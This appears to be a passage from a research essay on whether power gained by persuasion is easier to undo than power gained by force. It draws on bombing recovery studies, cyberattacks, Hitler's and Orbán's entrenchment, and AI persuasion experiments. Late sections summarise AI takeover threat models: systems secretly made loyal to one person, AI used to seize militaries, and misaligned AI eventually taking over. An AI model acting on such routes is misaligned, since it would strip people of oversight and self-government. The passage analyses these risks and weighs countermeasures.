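Suppose a police chief thinks the regime has a 30% chance of falling and expects 20 years in prison if it does. If he stays, he faces an average of 6 years in prison. He will not surrender for a 10-year sentence, but he may for a 3-year sentence if he trusts the government to protect him. His departure might convince his colleagues that the chance of collapse is 60%. Each of them would then face an average of 12 years for staying, and even the 10-year offer would start to look attractive.

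A government may therefore need to be very generous only to the first few defectors, and it can set a deadline so that nobody gains by waiting for others to go first. But if the regime looks certain to survive, p is close to zero and even a full pardon gives the police chief no reason to leave. The human allies of a misaligned AI would face much the same choice, so an amnesty would have to come while they still believed the AI could lose.

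## Recovery from bombing, sabotage and mass death

If survivors can soon repair what force and sabotage destroy, there is less reason to think that power won by persuasion is the easiest to undo. Most of the evidence comes from aerial bombing, because air forces recorded where they dropped bombs and later censuses show how those places fared. Many bombed places regained their population or income within a few decades, but some did not.

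### Bombed cities in Japan and Germany

American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities in the Second World War and destroyed almost half the buildings in them. A single raid on Tokyo in March 1945 killed at least 80,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein followed the populations of 303 Japanese cities from 1925 to 1965 to see whether the bombing changed where people lived in the long run. About four in five of these cities were almost undamaged in the war, so they could serve as a comparison.

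Davis and Weinstein measured each city's share of the national population and asked how much of the wartime change in that share remained later. If ρ is the part that remained, then

growth in share after the war = (ρ − 1) × change in share during the war

Here, ρ is the retained share for cities instead of beliefs. It is 1 if a city that shrank in the war never regains its place and 0 if the city recovers completely. Cities also grow and shrink for reasons unrelated to war, so Davis and Weinstein used only the part of the wartime change that deaths and destroyed buildings could explain.

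Brakman, Garretsen and Schramm (2003), in *The Strategic Bombing of German Cities during World War II*, applied the same method to Germany, where bombing had destroyed about 40% of the homes in the larger cities. These are the two sets of results, with the Japanese figures adjusted for how fast each city was growing before the war:

| | Year of follow-up | Share of the wartime change that remained |
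|---|---|---|
| Japan, 303 cities | 1960 | 24% |
| Japan, 303 cities | 1965 | none |
| West Germany, 79 cities | 1950 | 58% |
| West Germany, 79 cities | 1963 | 48% |
| East Germany, 21 cities | 1964 | all |

Most of the effect in Japan had gone within twenty years, though some may have remained, because the 1965 estimate has a margin of error of about 33 percentage points. Hiroshima and Nagasaki also returned to their earlier growth trends, though Hiroshima took longer than most cities.

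Brakman and colleagues think the different economic systems best explain the contrast between the two Germanies. Between 1950 and 1961 West Germany built 3.1 million homes and East Germany half a million, so the West built almost three times as many per head. The East German government also steered industry and workers to new towns such as Eisenhüttenstadt instead of rebuilding the old city centres. The result is uncertain because it rests on only 21 East German cities, but it suggests that recovery depends on both the bombing and what governments do afterwards.

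Housing mattered in the West too. Vonyó (2012), in *The bombing of Germany*, found that urban factories stood partly idle for lack of workers until the cities had rebuilt their homes.

A city can also recover while parts of it lag behind. In *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, Smith describes how he and two colleagues used aerial photographs to measure the damage to each neighbourhood in Tokyo. Decades later, the worst-hit neighbourhoods still had worse social and economic conditions and were less likely to have a registered neighbourhood association. The differences were modest, but they survived one of the fastest economic booms in history. Smith suggests that one reason may be the lack of any government programme to compensate the victims.

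### Vietnam and the 17th parallel

Japan and Germany were industrial countries with educated populations, so they may have been unusually good at rebuilding. Vietnam was one of the poorest countries in the world, and the United States dropped at least three times the weight of bombs on Indochina that it had dropped in the Second World War. In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) compared 584 districts to see whether the most heavily bombed were still poorer in 1999.

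Simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed districts would mislead, because commanders did not choose targets at random. American aircraft rarely attacked the poor north-western provinces near China, and this alone could make bombing appear to reduce poverty. Miguel and Roland therefore used a district's distance from the 17th parallel, the wartime border between North and South Vietnam, as a factor that affected how many bombs fell there but had no other connection with its later wealth. The heaviest fighting took place near the border, and in the neighbouring province of Quang Tri only 11 of 3,500 villages escaped bombing. But the great powers had chosen the 17th parallel in negotiations in 1954, and could have chosen the 16th or the 18th instead.

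For each degree of latitude further from the line, a district received about 17 fewer bombs, missiles and rockets per square kilometre, and its poverty rate was 0.44 percentage points lower. If bombing is the only reason why distance mattered, then

effect of one more bomb per km² = 0.44 / 17 ≈ 0.026 percentage points

The average district received about 32 bombs per square kilometre, which implies a 0.8-point increase in poverty, when 41% of Vietnamese were poor. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 3.5, so the bombing may have had no lasting effect on local poverty. Districts near the old border are also far from Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, the two richest markets. That distance probably made them poorer, which would exaggerate the estimated harm from bombing.

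In *Corrigendum to “The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam”*, Miguel and Roland (2023) admitted that they had placed the districts about two degrees too far north. They reported that correcting the mistake changed their estimates only modestly.

The heavily bombed provinces still seem to have been somewhat poorer than the others in 1992–93, but their consumption per person grew about one percentage point a year faster over the next decade. Government investment in these provinces in the early 1980s probably helped them recover.

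Comparing districts can't show how much the war harmed the country as a whole. If the war had reduced income equally in every district, Miguel and Roland would have found no effect. They note that in 2005 income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand, though the two countries differ in many other ways. The studies of Japanese and German cities have the same limitation, because a city's share of the population stays constant if every city shrinks by the same proportion.

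### Why people rebuild in the same place

Bombs destroy a city's buildings but leave most of the reasons to have a city in that place. Osaka still had its harbour in 1945. Davis and Weinstein stress such natural advantages, and point out that the same regions of Japan have been densely populated for much of the country's history. Most of the residents had also survived and still knew how to build ships or run a railway. In Japan and West Germany, owners usually kept their claim to a plot after the house on it had burned, so they had a reason to build again.

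The standard theory of economic growth adds that investment is most profitable where capital, meaning things like machines and buildings, has become scarce. Suppose output depends on capital K and labour L in the usual way:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where A stands for technology and institutions. The return on an extra unit of capital is then proportional to (L/K)^(2/3). If bombing destroys half the capital and leaves the workforce intact, L/K doubles and the return rises by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59%. Investors have good reason to put their money there until the missing capital is back.

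If half the workers die as well, L/K does not change, and neither does the return. Investors then have no special reason to rebuild, and the economy stays at half its former size until new workers arrive. This model therefore predicts fast recovery from destruction that spares people, but not from mass death.

### Bombs that did not explode

Laos is the main counterexample to fast recovery. For nine years, American aircraft dropped the equivalent of one bomb on it every eight minutes, and about a third of the bombs failed to explode. In *Collateral Damage*, Valencia Caicedo and Riaño (2020) divided the country into 2,216 squares and used satellite images of lights at night to estimate each square's prosperity. Almost 50 years after the war, bombed areas were still poorer. An increase of one standard deviation in the weight of bombs dropped was associated with 9.3% lower GDP per person. People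 who were young when the bombing began also received about 5% less schooling than average.

Yamada and Yamada (2021), in *The long-term causal effect of U.S. bombing missions on economic development*, also used night-time lights to compare villages in Laos, controlling for prewar population density. They found lasting harm in the north but no robust effect in the south, where much of the bombing took place.

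Research on Cambodia could reconcile these findings with those from Vietnam. Bombs are less likely to explode on soft ground, because the soil absorbs the impact that should set off the fuse. In *The aerial bombing of Cambodia and the recovery of communities* (2026), Lenhart, Norris and Ta compared communities just inside the bombed areas with those just outside, separately for soft and hard soil. On soft soil, women in bombed communities had worse health more than thirty years later, and households were poorer. On hard soil, where most bombs had exploded, bombed communities were healthier and richer than their neighbours, perhaps because they had replaced old roads and irrigation systems with better ones.

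The differences in health were small, at 6% to 7% of a standard deviation, but the mechanism is plausible. Farmers who fear buried explosives plant less land and use hand tools instead of ploughs, so the harm continues after the bombing ends. Miguel and Roland did not have complete data on unexploded bombs in Vietnam, and in an earlier version of their paper, *The Long Run Impact of Bombing Vietnam* (2006), they claimed only that recovery can be rapid "under certain conditions".

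### People are harder to replace than buildings

A recovery in a city's population does not undo the deaths. In the Japanese cities that suffered casualties, about 1% of residents died on average. Most of the fall in population came from people who moved away after their homes burned, so much of the recovery that Davis and Weinstein measured may have been these people returning.

Hiroshima is different, because the atomic bomb immediately killed at least a fifth of its residents. Its population could recover only through births and newcomers. In Germany, air raids killed an estimated 410,000 people, but between 11 and 14 million refugees arrived after the war, mostly Germans expelled by eastern European countries. A German city could therefore have more people in 1950 than in 1939 even though thousands of its former residents had died. If we measure the loss in lives, the retained share stays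 at 100%.

Who dies matters even if we care only about what a society can produce. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared two kinds of loss in German science: the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists, many of them Jewish, and the Allied bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment caused a temporary reduction a quarter as large. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so the world lost less than Germany did. If they had died, everyone would have lost their later discoveries.

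Equipment may matter more today than it did in the 1940s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research showing that scientists who lost specialised equipment in laboratory explosions, fires and floods published substantially less for a long time. A machine that a scientist spent ten years building may be almost as hard to replace as the scientist, while a university can order a new microscope.

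### Sabotage by computer

Cyberattacks usually kill few people and leave most machinery standing, so service can return quickly, but damaged control systems can take months to repair. On 23 December 2015 hackers took control of the computers of three Ukrainian electricity companies and switched off dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The hackers had also erased computers and corrupted the devices that let staff operate substations remotely, so for months afterwards engineers had to do some of the work on site.

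The NotPetya attack of June 2017 did far more damage. Hackers, whom the American and British governments identified as Russian military officers, hid a destructive program in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The program scrambled the contents of each computer it reached and spread to companies around the world within hours. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. The Danish shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and spent ten days reinstalling 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The program also wiped out all but one copy of the records that controlled access to Maersk's network. That copy, in Ghana, survived by luck because a power cut had taken the office offline.

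Three more recent attacks had very different effects:

- At the end of August 2025 hackers broke into the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which then stopped production for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit organisation, put the cost to the country at £1.9 billion, spread over some 5,000 organisations.

- In December 2025 hackers attacked about 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people. They ruined some of the control equipment, but the farms kept generating electricity and nobody lost power.

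- In January 2026 arsonists burned high-voltage cables in Berlin. About 45,000 households lost electricity in freezing weather, and some waited four days to get it back.

The attack on Jaguar Land Rover seems to have cost Britain far more than the Berlin fire cost Germany, although nothing burned. The harm depends on how many others rely on the damaged system and whether they have a substitute. However, all these victims recovered within days or months, and none of the attacks put anyone in power. These attacks are poor evidence about an attacker who could disable most of a country's systems at once.

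### What makes repair slow

Repair is slowest when the parts are scarce. Large electrical transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, manufacturers often build them to order, and in recent years buyers have commonly waited two years or more for them. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation in California. Because the rest of the grid was working, the electricity company was able to avoid a blackout by sending power along other routes, and to repair the site in 27 days.

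Damage everywhere at once turns a shortage into a queue. If repairers need new parts and can fit them as fast as they arrive, then

months to finish repairs = (damaged parts − spares in stock) / new parts delivered per month

Suppose a country has 10 spare transformers and can get two more each month. If saboteurs destroy eight, it can replace them all from its spares within weeks. If they destroy 58, about seven times as many, the last replacement arrives after 24 months. If they also hit the factories that make transformers, deliveries fall and the wait is even longer.

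Outside help speeds recovery. After the NotPetya cyberattack halted production at Merck, an American drug company, Merck borrowed vaccine doses from a government stockpile to supply its customers. Since Russia began attacking Ukraine's power stations with missiles in 2022, other European countries have sent Ukraine spare parts and sold it electricity. A country would not get this help from neighbours that had suffered the same attack.

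Ukraine has had to make repairs while the attacks continue. Its engineers have repaired many of the same power stations several times, and Russia has hit them again. In January 2026 strikes left about half of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heating. The studies of Japan, Germany and Indochina all measure recovery after the bombing had ended. If a misaligned AI disabled a country's infrastructure and could still do it again, its opponents would have to stop the AI before they could expect a recovery like Japan's.

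### Recovery from a collapse of civilisation

The worst case is a catastrophe that kills most people everywhere and destroys modern industry, leaving no outsiders to help. Some writers think humanity would probably recover even from this. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that survivors would have advantages the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops, tools to copy and libraries full of instructions. He cites Hiroshima as an example of human resilience. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez argued in 2020 that a collapse was unlikely to lead directly to extinction, because at least a few groups of survivors would probably find enough food and learn to produce more.

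The numbers give this view some support. If 99% of people died, about 80 million would be left, many times more than were alive when farming began. If their number then grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8 billion in

ln(100) / 0.01 ≈ 460 years

But for most of history the human population grew by less than 0.1% a year. At that rate the recovery would take at least 4,600 years, leaving much more time for something else to go wrong.

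Survivors may find it harder to rebuild industry than to regrow the population. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, which suggests that survivors could do it again. The industrial revolution began only once and then spread, so nobody can say how likely a second one would be. Britain relied on easily accessible coal to industrialise, and miners have since removed much of the most accessible coal. MacAskill considers this a serious obstacle to a second industrial revolution and a reason to leave the remaining coal in the ground.

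The only past collapses we can learn from were regional. The Greeks lost writing for several centuries after about 1200 BC, and regained it by adapting an alphabet from the Phoenicians, who lived across the sea. The city of Rome shrank from perhaps a million people at its height to a few tens of thousands in the early Middle Ages, and did not pass a million again until the 1930s. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover, even though the plague destroyed no buildings.

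Hiroshima is also weak evidence about recovery from a global collapse, because it rebuilt with food, materials and people from the rest of Japan, which itself received American aid. The historical record is also biased, because if our ancestors had failed to recover from a global disaster, nobody would be here to count the failure. The optimists may still be right, but nobody has observed a recovery from global collapse, so they are relying on reasoning about crops, coal and human ingenuity. They also assume that the survivors would be free to rebuild, which an AI that had caused the collapse and was still operating might prevent.

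## How influence won by persuasion becomes control that no longer needs it

Voters can remove a leader they regret electing only while he still needs their votes. Once he has entrenched himself, he can keep power after losing their support. Adolf Hitler entrenched himself in eighteen months. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán worked at it for sixteen years and still lost power in an election, though he had designed much of his system to survive a defeat.

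### From support to control

A leader who starts with persuasion typically becomes entrenched in five steps, and his opponents have fewer options after each one.

| Step | What he gains | What opponents can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Win support | Votes, money and activists | Argue back, support a rival, refuse to form a coalition with him |
| Take office | Control of appointments and the police | Vote him out, strike, refuse unlawful orders |
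| Change the rules | Election laws and a constitution that favour him | Deny him the votes he needs, go to court, win the next election by a larger margin |
| Capture courts, media and money | Judges who let him act, friendly news, rich allies | Campaign in person, appeal to foreign courts and lenders, win over insiders |
| Command force | Soldiers and police who obey him personally | Persuade soldiers to disobey, revolt, hope for foreign help |

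The order can vary, and a leader may work on several steps at once. But with each step, fewer people can remove him. If he has just won with 51% of the vote, a swing of two points is enough. After he has rewritten the election law, it may take ten points. Once soldiers obey him personally, he might stay in power even if the whole electorate turned against him, unless some of the soldiers did too.

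### Germany, January 1933 to August 1934

Hitler won many followers by persuasion, but never a majority in a free election. His party's share of the vote fell from 37% in July 1932 to 33% in November. President Paul von Hindenburg still made him chancellor on 30 January 1933, on the advice of conservatives who wanted to use his popular support and expected to control him.

Hitler's position was still weak. Only two other Nazis sat in the cabinet, parliament could vote him out, and Hindenburg, who had the army's loyalty, could dismiss him. Germans had also stopped a takeover before. When rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, millions went on strike, senior civil servants refused the rebels' orders, and the coup collapsed within days. But in 1933 about six million Germans were out of work, which made a strike riskier, and the Social Democrats and Communists distrusted each other too much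 to organise one together. Hitler had also come to office legally, so officials had less reason to refuse his orders.

Hitler gained armed force before he changed the constitution. Hermann Göring, one of the two other Nazi ministers, controlled the police in Prussia, by far the largest German state. In February he enlisted about 50,000 auxiliary policemen, mostly from the Nazi party's militias. After a fire in the parliament building on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech, assembly and the press, and the police arrested thousands of Communists. Even under these conditions, the Nazis won only 44% of the vote on 5 March and needed a conservative partner for a majority.

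Setting the constitution aside required a two-thirds vote in parliament. On 23 March, with Nazi stormtroopers in the building and the Communist deputies in prison or in hiding, parliament passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. It let the cabinet make laws without parliament, including laws that broke the constitution. The Catholic Centre Party voted for it after Hitler promised to respect the churches, and only the Social Democrats voted against. More deputies could have refused, though Hitler might then have taken the same powers by force.

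The Nazis then quickly took control of the courts, unions and newspapers. In April the government began dismissing Jews and political opponents from the civil service, including judges. Stormtroopers occupied the trade union offices on 2 May. A July law banned every party but the Nazis, and an October law put newspaper editors under state control.

That left Hindenburg and the army. The generals feared the stormtroopers, whose leaders wanted to absorb the army into their own force. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 Hitler had those leaders and other rivals murdered, at least 85 people, and the army command welcomed it. Hindenburg died on 2 August. Hitler took over the president's powers the same day, and soldiers swore an oath of obedience to him personally. From then on, Germans who had changed their minds about him had no lawful way to remove him. Some of his officers tried to kill him in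 July 1944 and failed.

### Hungary, 2010 to 2026

Orbán relied much more on votes and much less on violence. In April 2010 his party, Fidesz, won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats, which let it amend the constitution on its own. Fidesz wrote a new constitution, in force from January 2012, and put rules on subjects such as the courts and elections into "cardinal laws", which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. A future government with an ordinary majority would have been able to pass a budget but not to change the constitution or the cardinal laws.

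Fidesz also filled the offices that were supposed to restrain it. In 2011 it removed András Baka, the head of the highest court, who had criticised its plans for the judiciary. It did this by renaming the court and setting qualifications for the top post that he did not meet. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele writes in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) that many of Orbán's later appointees had terms of six, nine or twelve years, while a parliament lasts four. Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, was prosecutor general from 2010 to 2025 and never prosecuted anyone in Orbán's circle. He then became president of the Constitutional Court, with a term until 2037. People loyal to Orbán also took over about 80% of media outlets.

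The constitution also required a three-member Fiscal Council to consent to any budget, and it let the president dissolve parliament and call an election if no budget had passed by 31 March. Scheppele calls this arrangement a trap door. All three members were Orbán appointees, with terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Two of them were enough to block a budget, so with the president's help they could have forced a new government into another election in any spring Fidesz chose.

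Orbán gained the least control over armed force. He created a well-paid counter-terrorism police force, TEK, under his former bodyguard, and Scheppele writes that everyone knew it worked for him personally. Nobody found out whether TEK would have kept him in office, because he conceded quickly when he lost. He also depended on outsiders in a way that Hitler did not. The European Union had been withholding billions of euros from Hungary since December 2022 over corruption and attacks on the courts, and this hurt the economy.

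### How Orbán's rules armed his successor

Péter Magyar belonged to Fidesz for twenty years before he turned against it. Few Hungarians had heard of him three years before the election of 12 April 2026, when his party, Tisza, won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament and Fidesz won 52.

The election law caused much of this. As Scheppele explained in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026), some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters while city districts had up to 90,000, so a rural vote could count for three times as much. The law also gave extra seats to any party that won by a wide margin. Both rules had helped Fidesz, because it dominated the countryside and its opponents rarely campaigned there. Magyar spent most of two years in the villages, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day. His crowds grew as people saw how many others wanted change, much as Kuran's model of hidden opposition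 predicts.

Tisza won 54% of the vote. Strict proportionality would have given it about 107 of the 199 seats, enough to govern but 26 short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. But the electoral system Orbán had built gives the winner extra seats, and this time they went to Tisza. The legal scholar Wojciech Sadurski points out in *Special Feature* (2026) that Fidesz had won almost exactly the same shares of votes and seats in 2022.

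A rule that Orbán's party, Fidesz, passed in 2013 also helped Magyar. It barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments. Scheppele had expected the president and the court to block Magyar's most important reforms, but when the amendments came, neither had the power to stop them.

Poland's experience suggests how much the extra seats mattered. Donald Tusk's coalition defeated the Law and Justice party in 2023 but had no two-thirds majority. A president allied with that party can refuse to sign laws, and the party's appointees still fill the Constitutional Tribunal. By Scheppele's account, Tusk's government had achieved only modest gains after almost three years. Magyar's government would probably have faced similar obstacles if the same votes had given it 107 seats.

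The two kinds of entrenchment in Hungary worked differently. A rule that favours the strongest party helps whichever party is strongest, but a judge or auditor chosen for his loyalty remains loyal to the party that chose him after it loses an election, and the new government has to find a way to remove him or work around him.

### What Magyar's government has undone

Magyar took office in May 2026. Carothers (2026) writes in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?* that he has an enormous amount of work to do and "an enormous amount of power to do it". Two constitutional amendments, in June and July, made most of the changes. The table shows the situation in early December. It is based mainly on ČT24's review of the first six months, *Magyarova očista přináší první výsledky, ale i nové otázky*, and Pro TV's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui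 țării*.

| Area | Changed | Not yet undone |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | An eight-year lifetime limit bars Orbán from returning | Orbán still leads Fidesz |
| President | Parliament ended Tamás Sulyok's term in July and elected Baka in August | |
| Constitutional Court | Four judges had to leave at 70, including Polt, and the judges now elect their own president | Most of Orbán's appointees remain |
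| Budget | The Fiscal Council has lost its veto | The deficit is well above the EU limit |
| Media | A new law governs public broadcasting | A foundation set up by Orbán's allies still holds hundreds of outlets |
| Public money | A new agency hunts for stolen assets, and the state has taken back property from 16 foundations | Most recoveries are still to come, and EU prosecutors have not started work |
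| Constitution | Fewer laws need a two-thirds vote | Orbán's constitution is still in force |

In late May the government also reached an agreement with the EU to release €16.4 billion if Hungary carries out reforms. In September the European Commission proposed paying out €4.2 billion. But the EU has not closed the disciplinary procedure it opened against Hungary in 2018, and in November the Commission was still criticising how courts allocate cases and the limited oversight of secret surveillance.

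Magyar wants to replace Orbán's constitution and put the new one to a referendum. He had planned to begin consultation in September, but Pester Lloyd's *Magyar kündigt gesellschaftliche Debatte über neue Verfassung an* (2026) reports that he announced the public debate only at the start of December.

Orbán also still has supporters. Fidesz won 38% of the vote in April, but by August it was polling at around 20%, according to The Bulwark's *What Does Hungary’s New President Mean for Its Post-Orbán Future?*. Some of its voters may have backed it mainly because it was in power, and others may return if Magyar has to cut spending. Orbán lost elections in 2002 and 2006, then came back in 2010 stronger than before.

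### The dispute over the methods

The July amendment passed by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. A single sentence in it ended Sulyok's term three years early. If he had refused to sign it, parliament could have impeached him and a temporary president would have signed instead. He signed on 18 July and declared that his successor would be illegitimate.

Fidesz calls the changes political revenge. In Infostart's *Hidvéghi Balázs* (2026), the Fidesz politician Balázs Hidvéghi complains that they apply retroactively and target particular people. He objects most to a new limit of twelve years in parliament, which counts years already served and so keeps many leading Fidesz politicians out of the next election. Gergely Gulyás announced his resignation as the party's parliamentary leader because he could not stand again.

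Fidesz used the same methods when it governed, but some of its longstanding critics have raised similar objections. Amnesty International said that Sulyok had a right to a fair procedure, and Human Rights Watch said that the changes recalled the Fidesz era. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) noted that the public had five days to comment on the draft, although ordinary bills require at least eight. Baka's own case is also awkward for the government, because the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Hungary had violated Baka's rights under Orbán by passing legislation aimed at him alone.

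Magyar's defenders reply that the context is different. The Bulwark argues that Orbán's appointees, working together, could have sabotaged the return to democracy, and that a government that followed every rule Orbán had written would have left his system in place. *The Case for Constitutional Disobedience* (2026), an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, suggests that breaking a constitution may even be a legal duty when it is necessary to rebuild democracy. Magyar did not need to break the constitution, since it allowed him to amend it.

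Some of the changes are easier to justify in context than others. Removing the Fiscal Council's veto ended the budget trap, and Sulyok could then delay ordinary laws or send them to the Constitutional Court but not stop them alone. The government therefore removed him largely for what he might do with fairly limited powers. The twelve-year limit is harder to defend, since it doesn't dismantle anything Orbán built. Scheppele's test for a restored democracy, as the Kellogg Institute's *Democracy Paradox Podcast* summarises it, is whether the country can hold another free and fair election in which power can change hands. If Fidesz's best-known politicians can't run in 2030, a Tisza victory that year will be weaker evidence that Hungary has passed this test.

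Recent events are more encouraging. On 3 November parliament passed a law on protecting state assets 26 hours after receiving the bill. Baka, whom Tisza had chosen as president, refused to sign it and sent it to the Constitutional Court. As Vallach reports in *Maďarský Ústavný súd rozhodol o zákone o ochrane štátneho majetku*, the court struck down several provisions on 3 December. Magyar blamed lobbying by oligarchs and promised to settle the matter within days, so it is too early to say whether he will accept the court's limits.

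The Venice Commission, which advises European countries on constitutional law, will consider Sulyok's removal on 11–12 December, according to Sereg (2026) in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. In 2024 the Commission told Poland that it could not summarily dismiss judges appointed under the previous government. The Commission's opinions are not binding, and Sulyok has already left office.

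### How often recoveries last

V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg, scores how democratic countries are and has studied how they recover from autocratization, a substantial and sustained decline in democracy. In *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (2025), Marina Nord and colleagues counted 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023. In 102 of them, or 52%, renewed democratization closely followed, a pattern they call a U-turn. Scheppele reports that nearly 70% of these U-turns ended in democracy. Of 39 countries in the study whose democracies broke down completely, 33 became democracies again.

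Matías Bianchi, Nic Cheeseman and Jennifer Cyr are much less hopeful in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025). They looked at countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 and found that nearly 90% did not keep their regained level of democracy for five years.

Both findings can be true, because one concerns how often countries recover and the other how often those recoveries last. If 100 countries become less democratic, 50 recover, and 45 of those slip back within five years, then half have made a U-turn but only five have kept what they regained. The studies also cover different periods, and the critics' figure leaves out the recoveries that followed the Second World War and most of those at the end of the Cold War.

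A country's failure to sustain its regained level of democracy can also be mild or serious. On a scale from 0 to 1, a country might fall from 0.75 to 0.45, recover to 0.72 and then slip to 0.65. Its voters can probably still remove a government. Scheppele describes the relapses as new autocratic episodes, which would be more serious.

Both studies combine democratic declines caused by coups, invasions and elected leaders who slowly rewrite the rules, so their totals can't show whether power won by persuasion is easier to undo than power won by force. Scheppele thinks the clearest stable recoveries followed the total defeat of the Axis powers and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Rulers who lose office in elections today usually keep many supporters and can try again. If she is right, voters may find it fairly easy to remove a leader who won power by persuasion but hard to keep him, or someone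 like him, from coming back.

### Replacing the people who can refuse

Even an entrenched ruler needs other people. Hitler needed obedient soldiers, and Orbán needed clerks. After Orbán's defeat, scans leaked from one ministry after another of documents that his officials had ordered staff to shred. Many state employees also wrote to Magyar's team to offer their loyalty. The Berlin coup of 1920 failed because too many people refused to work for it.

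The research organisation Forethought argues in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could end a ruler's dependence on other people's cooperation. If AI systems and robots could do the jobs of soldiers, officials and workers, a ruler could replace them all with machines that obey only him. Strikes would then have little effect, and he could eventually replace even the allies who had helped him take over.

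Forethought describes how a leader who starts with only popularity might gain control that no longer depends on it. A well-liked president announces that AI systems will work throughout the government and must put his instructions first, with only minimal checks that they obey the law. Newspapers protest and officials resign, but the courts let him go ahead, and AI systems fill the empty posts. The resignations might once have stopped him, but here they let him replace officials sooner.

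The report describes two further dangers. The head of an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to him and have them pass that loyalty on to later systems, until systems loyal to him controlled military robots. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to design weapons, plan strategy or break into military computers. A group might need to control only part of an army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

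Most of the report is about human rulers, but it also considers misaligned AI. If developers unknowingly failed to align their AI systems, someone might use those systems to seize power and succeed for a time, until the systems themselves took over. That ruler would depend on machines instead of soldiers. Like the conservatives who made Hitler chancellor, he would be useful to a partner that would soon no longer need him.

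There are good reasons to doubt parts of this argument. Forethought itself says the argument depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that most of the danger also depends on governments and armies deploying such AI. It expects automation to take time, and does not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default, because there will be pressure to make them follow the law. It also believes countermeasures could make the risk very low. For example, it recommends that armies buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

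Taking power would also require less automation than keeping it. A few thousand robots might be enough to seize a capital, but they would need electricity, spare parts and repairs. As long as people supplied these, a strike could still hurt the new ruler, as one did in 1920. He would be safe from strikes only once machines had taken over most of the economy or he could force people to keep working.

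AI could even make refusal more reliable. Human soldiers sometimes fire on crowds because they are afraid or because their comrades do. A system trained to reject unlawful orders might reject them every time, across thousands of copies. But if the training went wrong or someone tampered with it, every copy might obey. Rulers have found it hard to be sure of their armies because people rarely behave so uniformly.

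No ruler has yet replaced his army with machines, so these arguments rest on reasoning about technology that does not exist. If they are right, the most important decision would be whose orders a country's military AI must follow. A popular leader could make that decision while he still needed votes, perhaps years before any coup attempt, and his opponents would have to contest it then.

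## How fast AI persuasion fades, and what continuous contact would change

A leader who has not yet entrenched himself needs his supporters to keep agreeing with him. If their agreement fades within months of his last speech, his opponents may only have to stop him from reaching people and wait. Experiments with AI chatbots give some idea of how quickly such agreement fades, but nearly all of them test a single conversation. An AI that people talked to every day could renew its influence before it wore off.

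### Ten months after one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up so far. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI who argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

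| Persuaders | Number | Average effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI systems | 6 | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

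In September 2026, the researchers recontacted the roughly 4,000 people from the first three experiments, and 2,782 of them rated the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, so the AI kept about 14% of its effect and the humans 5%. Given the margin of error, the AI's remaining effect could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3 points, so a little of its influence had probably survived. The human persuaders' remaining effect could easily be zero.

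The follow-up showed no sign that the AI's effect faded faster, though the researchers had some reason to expect it would. The AI's long, rapid messages may leave people little time to think of objections, and opinions people adopt without much thought tend to be less stable.

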